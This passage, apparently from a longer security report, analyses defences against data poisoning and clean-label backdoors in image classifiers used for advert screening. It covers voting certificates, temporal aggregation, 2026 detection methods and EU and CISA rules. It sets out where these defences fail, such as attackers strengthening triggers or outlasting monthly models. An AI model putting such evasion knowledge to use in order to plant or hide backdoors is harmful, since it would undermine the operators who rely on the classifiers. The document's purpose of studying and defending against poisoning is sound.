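At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the classifier makes twice as many mistakes as an ordinary one. On a platform with a million adverts a day and the same error rates, that would be 50,000 extra mistakes daily. On ImageNet, the published robust model lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy, and the researchers didn't test the attack on it. Raising $\varepsilon$ to cover a stronger trigger lowers accuracy further, while an attacker can strengthen the trigger just by risking being a little more visible.

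### Voting by separately trained models

Some defences come with a proof. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes one in which the operator divides the training set into separate parts and trains one small model on each. A fixed formula assigns each item to a part based only on the item itself, so adding other items never changes where it goes. For an image, the formula can add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. To classify an advert, all the models vote.

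A poisoned item ends up in one part, so it can influence only one model. Suppose 50 models judge a forbidden advert, and 38 vote *forbidden*, 10 *acceptable* and 2 a third label. In the worst case, each poisoned item turns one *forbidden* vote into an *acceptable* one, which narrows the gap of 28 by two. After 14 such changes the vote is tied at 24 each. If ties go to *forbidden*, the answer is safe against 14 poisoned items. If they go to *acceptable*, it is safe against 13. In general, the number is

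$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_{\text{first}} - n_{\text{second}} - b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_{\text{first}}$ and $n_{\text{second}}$ are the votes for the top two labels, and $b$ is 1 if a tie would go to the second label and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

This number is a certificate for one input. It also covers backdoors, because the input can be a forbidden advert with the trigger on it. The operator can calculate the number without knowing whether anyone has poisoned the data. If an attack used at most 13 items and the vote is 38 to 10, the models would have given the same answer without the attack. An operator could have a person check adverts with a close vote.

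Fourteen items is far fewer than the 778 in the ImageNet attack. Even a unanimous vote by 50 models is safe against only 25. To tolerate 778, an operator would need at least 1,556 models, and each would get only about 820 of ImageNet's images, fewer than one for each of its 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against nine added or deleted training images. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to learn from little data, they could certify at least half against over 500.

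A certificate covers the worst case, in which a single item can take over a model. In practice, 778 triggered images spread over 50 models come to about 16 each. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest for language models, each small model might not learn the trigger. Voting could then protect against far more than 14 items, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

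In a retraining loop, the certificate can also guarantee less than it seems to. Every difference between the poisoned training set and the one the operator would have had without the attack counts towards the tolerance. If a loop labels a fixed number of items, each poisoned advert it selects replaces an honest one. That makes two differences, so a tolerance of 14 covers only seven poisoned adverts. A model that has learned from poison may also select different honest adverts in the next round, adding more differences. And if all 50 models start from last month's version of a shared model, any poison from last month has already reached all of them.

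The second version of Levine and Feizi's defence tolerates over 300 changed labels on CIFAR-10. It gives every model all of the unlabelled images and divides only the labels among the models, so it must assume the images are trustworthy. It is useful against a dishonest annotator, but an advertiser who submits triggered images violates that assumption.

Better mathematics may not improve these numbers much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an input right, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If this is true, dividing the data among small models and having them vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided those models use the most data-efficient training method. An operator could then improve the defence substantially only by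 finding models that learn from fewer examples.

### Limiting how long poison can matter

Wang and Feizi limit the attacker's time instead of his number of items. Every item gets a date when it becomes available for collection. An attacker can choose when to upload but can't backdate an upload, as long as the operator records the dates reliably. They measure an attack in two ways:

$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1$$

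Here $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the dates of the first and last poisoned items, and $t_{\text{end}}$ is the date collection ends. If an attacker uploads poison from March to May and collection ends in August, the duration is three months and the earliness is six months.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, also uses voting. Suppose the advert platform trains a new model each month on the last two months of adverts and lets the latest 11 models vote. An attack that began in the last three months can affect only the three newest models. If the other eight all reject a racist advert with the trigger, the platform rejects it, however many poisoned adverts the attacker submitted. An attack that lasted three months and then stopped affects four models, because the model trained a month after it stopped still uses data from the attack's last month.

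If its 11 models would otherwise agree, the platform can withstand poisoning in the five most recent months of data. With six months of poisoned data, the affected models are a majority.

The majority vote also delays learning from honest data. If a new kind of scam appears in June, only the models trained from June onwards can recognise it. Blocking it takes six of the 11 votes, so even if each new model learns it perfectly, the platform needs six months to start blocking it. With three models, the platform would need two months but could withstand only one month of poisoned data. For any odd number of models, it can withstand one month less of poisoned data than it takes to learn something new. A platform that retrains to catch new scams quickly can't accept a long delay, though it could block urgent cases with a separate rule.

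A certificate of this kind is suited to short attacks. The main Double-Cross experiments needed only one round of poisoning, but the attack on smaller pictures took 50. An attacker willing to continue that long would outlast any reasonable number of monthly models.

Wang and Feizi also built a test with a changing data stream, which most work on defences lacks. It uses 191,939 news headlines published over 71 months, and most of the 41 categories appear in only some of those months. At each step, a model trained on all earlier months sorts the next month's headlines. This tests whether a defence can keep up with real changes in the data, but it uses headlines rather than images with a hidden trigger.

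Wang and Chaudhuri's untested proposal of averaging a model over many updates would also reduce the effect of a short burst. They suggest using the average of the parameters from the second half of training:

$$\bar{\theta}_t = \frac{2}{t} \sum_{s=t/2}^{t} \theta_s$$

In the two-feature advert model, suppose the attacker needs a trigger weight of 3.6, and his adverts raise it from 0 to 5 just before the last tenth of the stream. If the weights are averaged over the second half of the stream, the trigger's weight is 5 for only a fifth of that period, so its average is 1 and the attack fails. If he raises the weight to 5 before the halfway point and it stays there, the average is also 5 and the attack succeeds. Averaging would therefore force him to start earlier, but honest adverts don't reduce the trigger's weight while he waits.

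### Before and after release

An operator can hold new data for a month before training on it. If users report an advertiser or the platform closes his account during that month, the operator can discard everything he sent. This defence works against accounts that misbehave early, but the Double-Cross attacker uploads only harmless adverts until the backdoor is in place, so nobody has a reason to report him. The delay also keeps the model a month out of date.

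A trusted test set that outsiders can't contribute to reveals a general loss of accuracy but not a backdoor. To catch a backdoor, the operator can run the old version alongside the new one on live uploads and have people review the adverts that only the new version accepts. The first time the attacker uses the trigger, the forbidden advert carrying it should appear among them. With a million uploads a day, and 0.2% of them accepted only by the new version (a made-up rate), reviewers would have 2,000 adverts to check daily. The comparison fails once the operator replaces the old version with one that already has the backdoor.

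To roll back to a version from before the attack, an operator needs to have kept old models for long enough and to find out when the first poisoned item arrived. The latest version that seemed to work may already contain a backdoor that nobody has used yet. Rolling back also discards what the model has learned since then, unless the operator has stored the data and can retrain on it.

A defender can also damage the trigger before it reaches the classifier, for example by slightly blurring or compressing each upload. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mention this kind of defence but didn't test it on their attack. An attacker can practise against a fixed transformation, and can make up for some of the damage by strengthening the trigger.

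Operators can also scan a finished model for signs of a backdoor. Many scanners try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for one small change that pushes all kinds of images towards the same label. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues think such methods might apply to Double-Cross, because the finished model behaves much like a trojaned one. However, they expect some of these methods to work poorly against a faint trigger spread over the whole image.

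### Detection methods published in 2026

**SAGE** looks for poisoned examples in the training data and assumes that someone has already found a few. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues give it 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different set of pictures converts every image into a list of features. SAGE then compares each unchecked image $i$ with the verified ones:

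$$\text{suspicion}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

Here $\text{sim}(i,j)$ measures how similar the features of two images are, $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate, and $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. With two poisoned examples and 20 clean ones, it removes the image only if the poisoned examples' average weight is at least ten times that of the clean ones.

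Han and colleagues tested seven clean-label attacks. Three of them target a single chosen image without a trigger, and SAGE reduced their success rates on CIFAR-10 to 5% or less. It was less effective against the four backdoors, each of which used 500 poisoned images:

| Backdoor attack | Success rate without a defence | Success rate with SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% |
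| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% |

The last three attacks put a fixed trigger on carefully chosen images. A competing defence cut their success rates to about 10% or less, but left the classifier only 46% to 55% accurate. With SAGE, accuracy stayed above 92%.

These are good results for so little verified data, but the dataset was fixed and no attacker tried to evade SAGE. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might make the poisoned images less alike. The verified clean images also have to represent every class. When the researchers picked them at random instead, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, up from about 200. Acceptable adverts range from garden chairs to insurance, so two examples would represent very little of that class. SAGE seems most useful for cleaning up after an operator has caught a triggered advert and traced a couple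 of related ones in the training data.

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) describes a way to check a finished model for backdoors without access to its training data. For each label, the method trains a small adapter to push the model towards that label and measures how much the adapter has to change. If a backdoor already leads to the label, a small change in a direction the model is already biased towards should be enough. The auditor needs some clean images but no example of the trigger.

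When a fifth of the training data carried a trigger and a wrong label, the method correctly identified the target label 86.7% of the time. It did much worse with less poison, and on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the labels it flagged included the target only 42% of the time. None of the methods tested could identify the target of Narcissus, the only clean-label attack in the study. Once the researchers knew the target, they could still remove the backdoor. This brought the attack's success rate below 9% on three kinds of network, while accuracy fell by about 2 to 5 percentage points.

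If the target label is unknown, the method makes a short list of labels, removes the suspected backdoor for each in turn and checks which removal stops the attack. The short list contained the right label for three of four networks. But an auditor who has never seen the trigger can't directly measure whether the attack has stopped, so it is unclear how well the check would work in practice.

The operator of the advert screen can guess that an attacker wants *acceptable*, but needs to know whether there is a backdoor at all. On models without one, the method raised a false alarm 25% of the time, and 41.7% of the time when there were ten labels. An operator who scanned a clean model after each weekly update would get about 13 false alarms a year at the 25% rate. The method also ranks labels by how far their scores lie from the median, which is almost useless to an auditor when there are only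 two labels.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study the reverse of clean-label poisoning, an attack that leaves the training images untouched but makes some of the labels wrong. Changing 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 planted a backdoor that worked 99.7% of the time. Their defence compares each label with its image, using features from a public network that was not trained on the suspect labels. This could help an operator whose users supply labels, as Gmail's spammers did, but it gives no reason to suspect an advert that is correctly labelled *acceptable*.

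Two of their findings are relevant to detection more generally. The first is that detection depends on which model supplies the features. They measured detection by the probability that a poisoned item looks more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The same test scored 0.546 using features from the poisoned model and 0.967 using features from the public network. A retraining loop that checks new data with its own current model may therefore be relying on a model the attacker has already poisoned.

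A better detection score doesn't guarantee a safer model. A well-known method for finding label errors scored higher than Dey and Islam's method on two of four pairs of classes, but on one of those two pairs, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often after retraining as it did with theirs. With their method, the attack still succeeded about 24% of the time on the three harder pairs. To find out whether a filter works, an operator has to retrain the model on the data the filter keeps and then try the attack.

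None of the three studies used a changing stream of data:

| Method | What the defender needs | Tested on clean-label backdoors | Tested on a changing stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | The training data, and a few verified examples including known poison | Yes, four; success rates of 13% to 46% remained | No |
| Arazzi and Nocera | The finished model and some clean images | Yes, one; the method couldn't reliably name its target | No |
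| Dey and Islam | The training data and a public image network | No, only wrong labels | No |

### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning. The article doesn't prescribe a test or a maximum attack success rate.

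The article also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, which the law calls feedback loops. SageMaker's practice of training on the model's own labels could create such a loop. An advertiser's triggered uploads come from outside, so the general duty to protect against data poisoning fits them better.

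These duties don't apply yet. The EU has moved the dates for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Ordinary advert screening and spam filtering aren't on the list, so Article 15 probably won't cover the examples that researchers most often use when discussing this attack.

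The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI published voluntary guidance, *AI Data Security*, in May 2025 with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to get data from reliable sources, record its origin and use digital signatures to detect changes, and it discusses poisoned web datasets of the kind Carlini and colleagues studied. Signatures and checksums would expose an image that someone replaced after the dataset's maintainers had approved it, but not an advert that was already poisoned when its sender submitted it. The guidance also recommends looking for anomalies before training. In a loop that selects uncertain items on purpose, this filtering can remove the items the model was meant to learn from.
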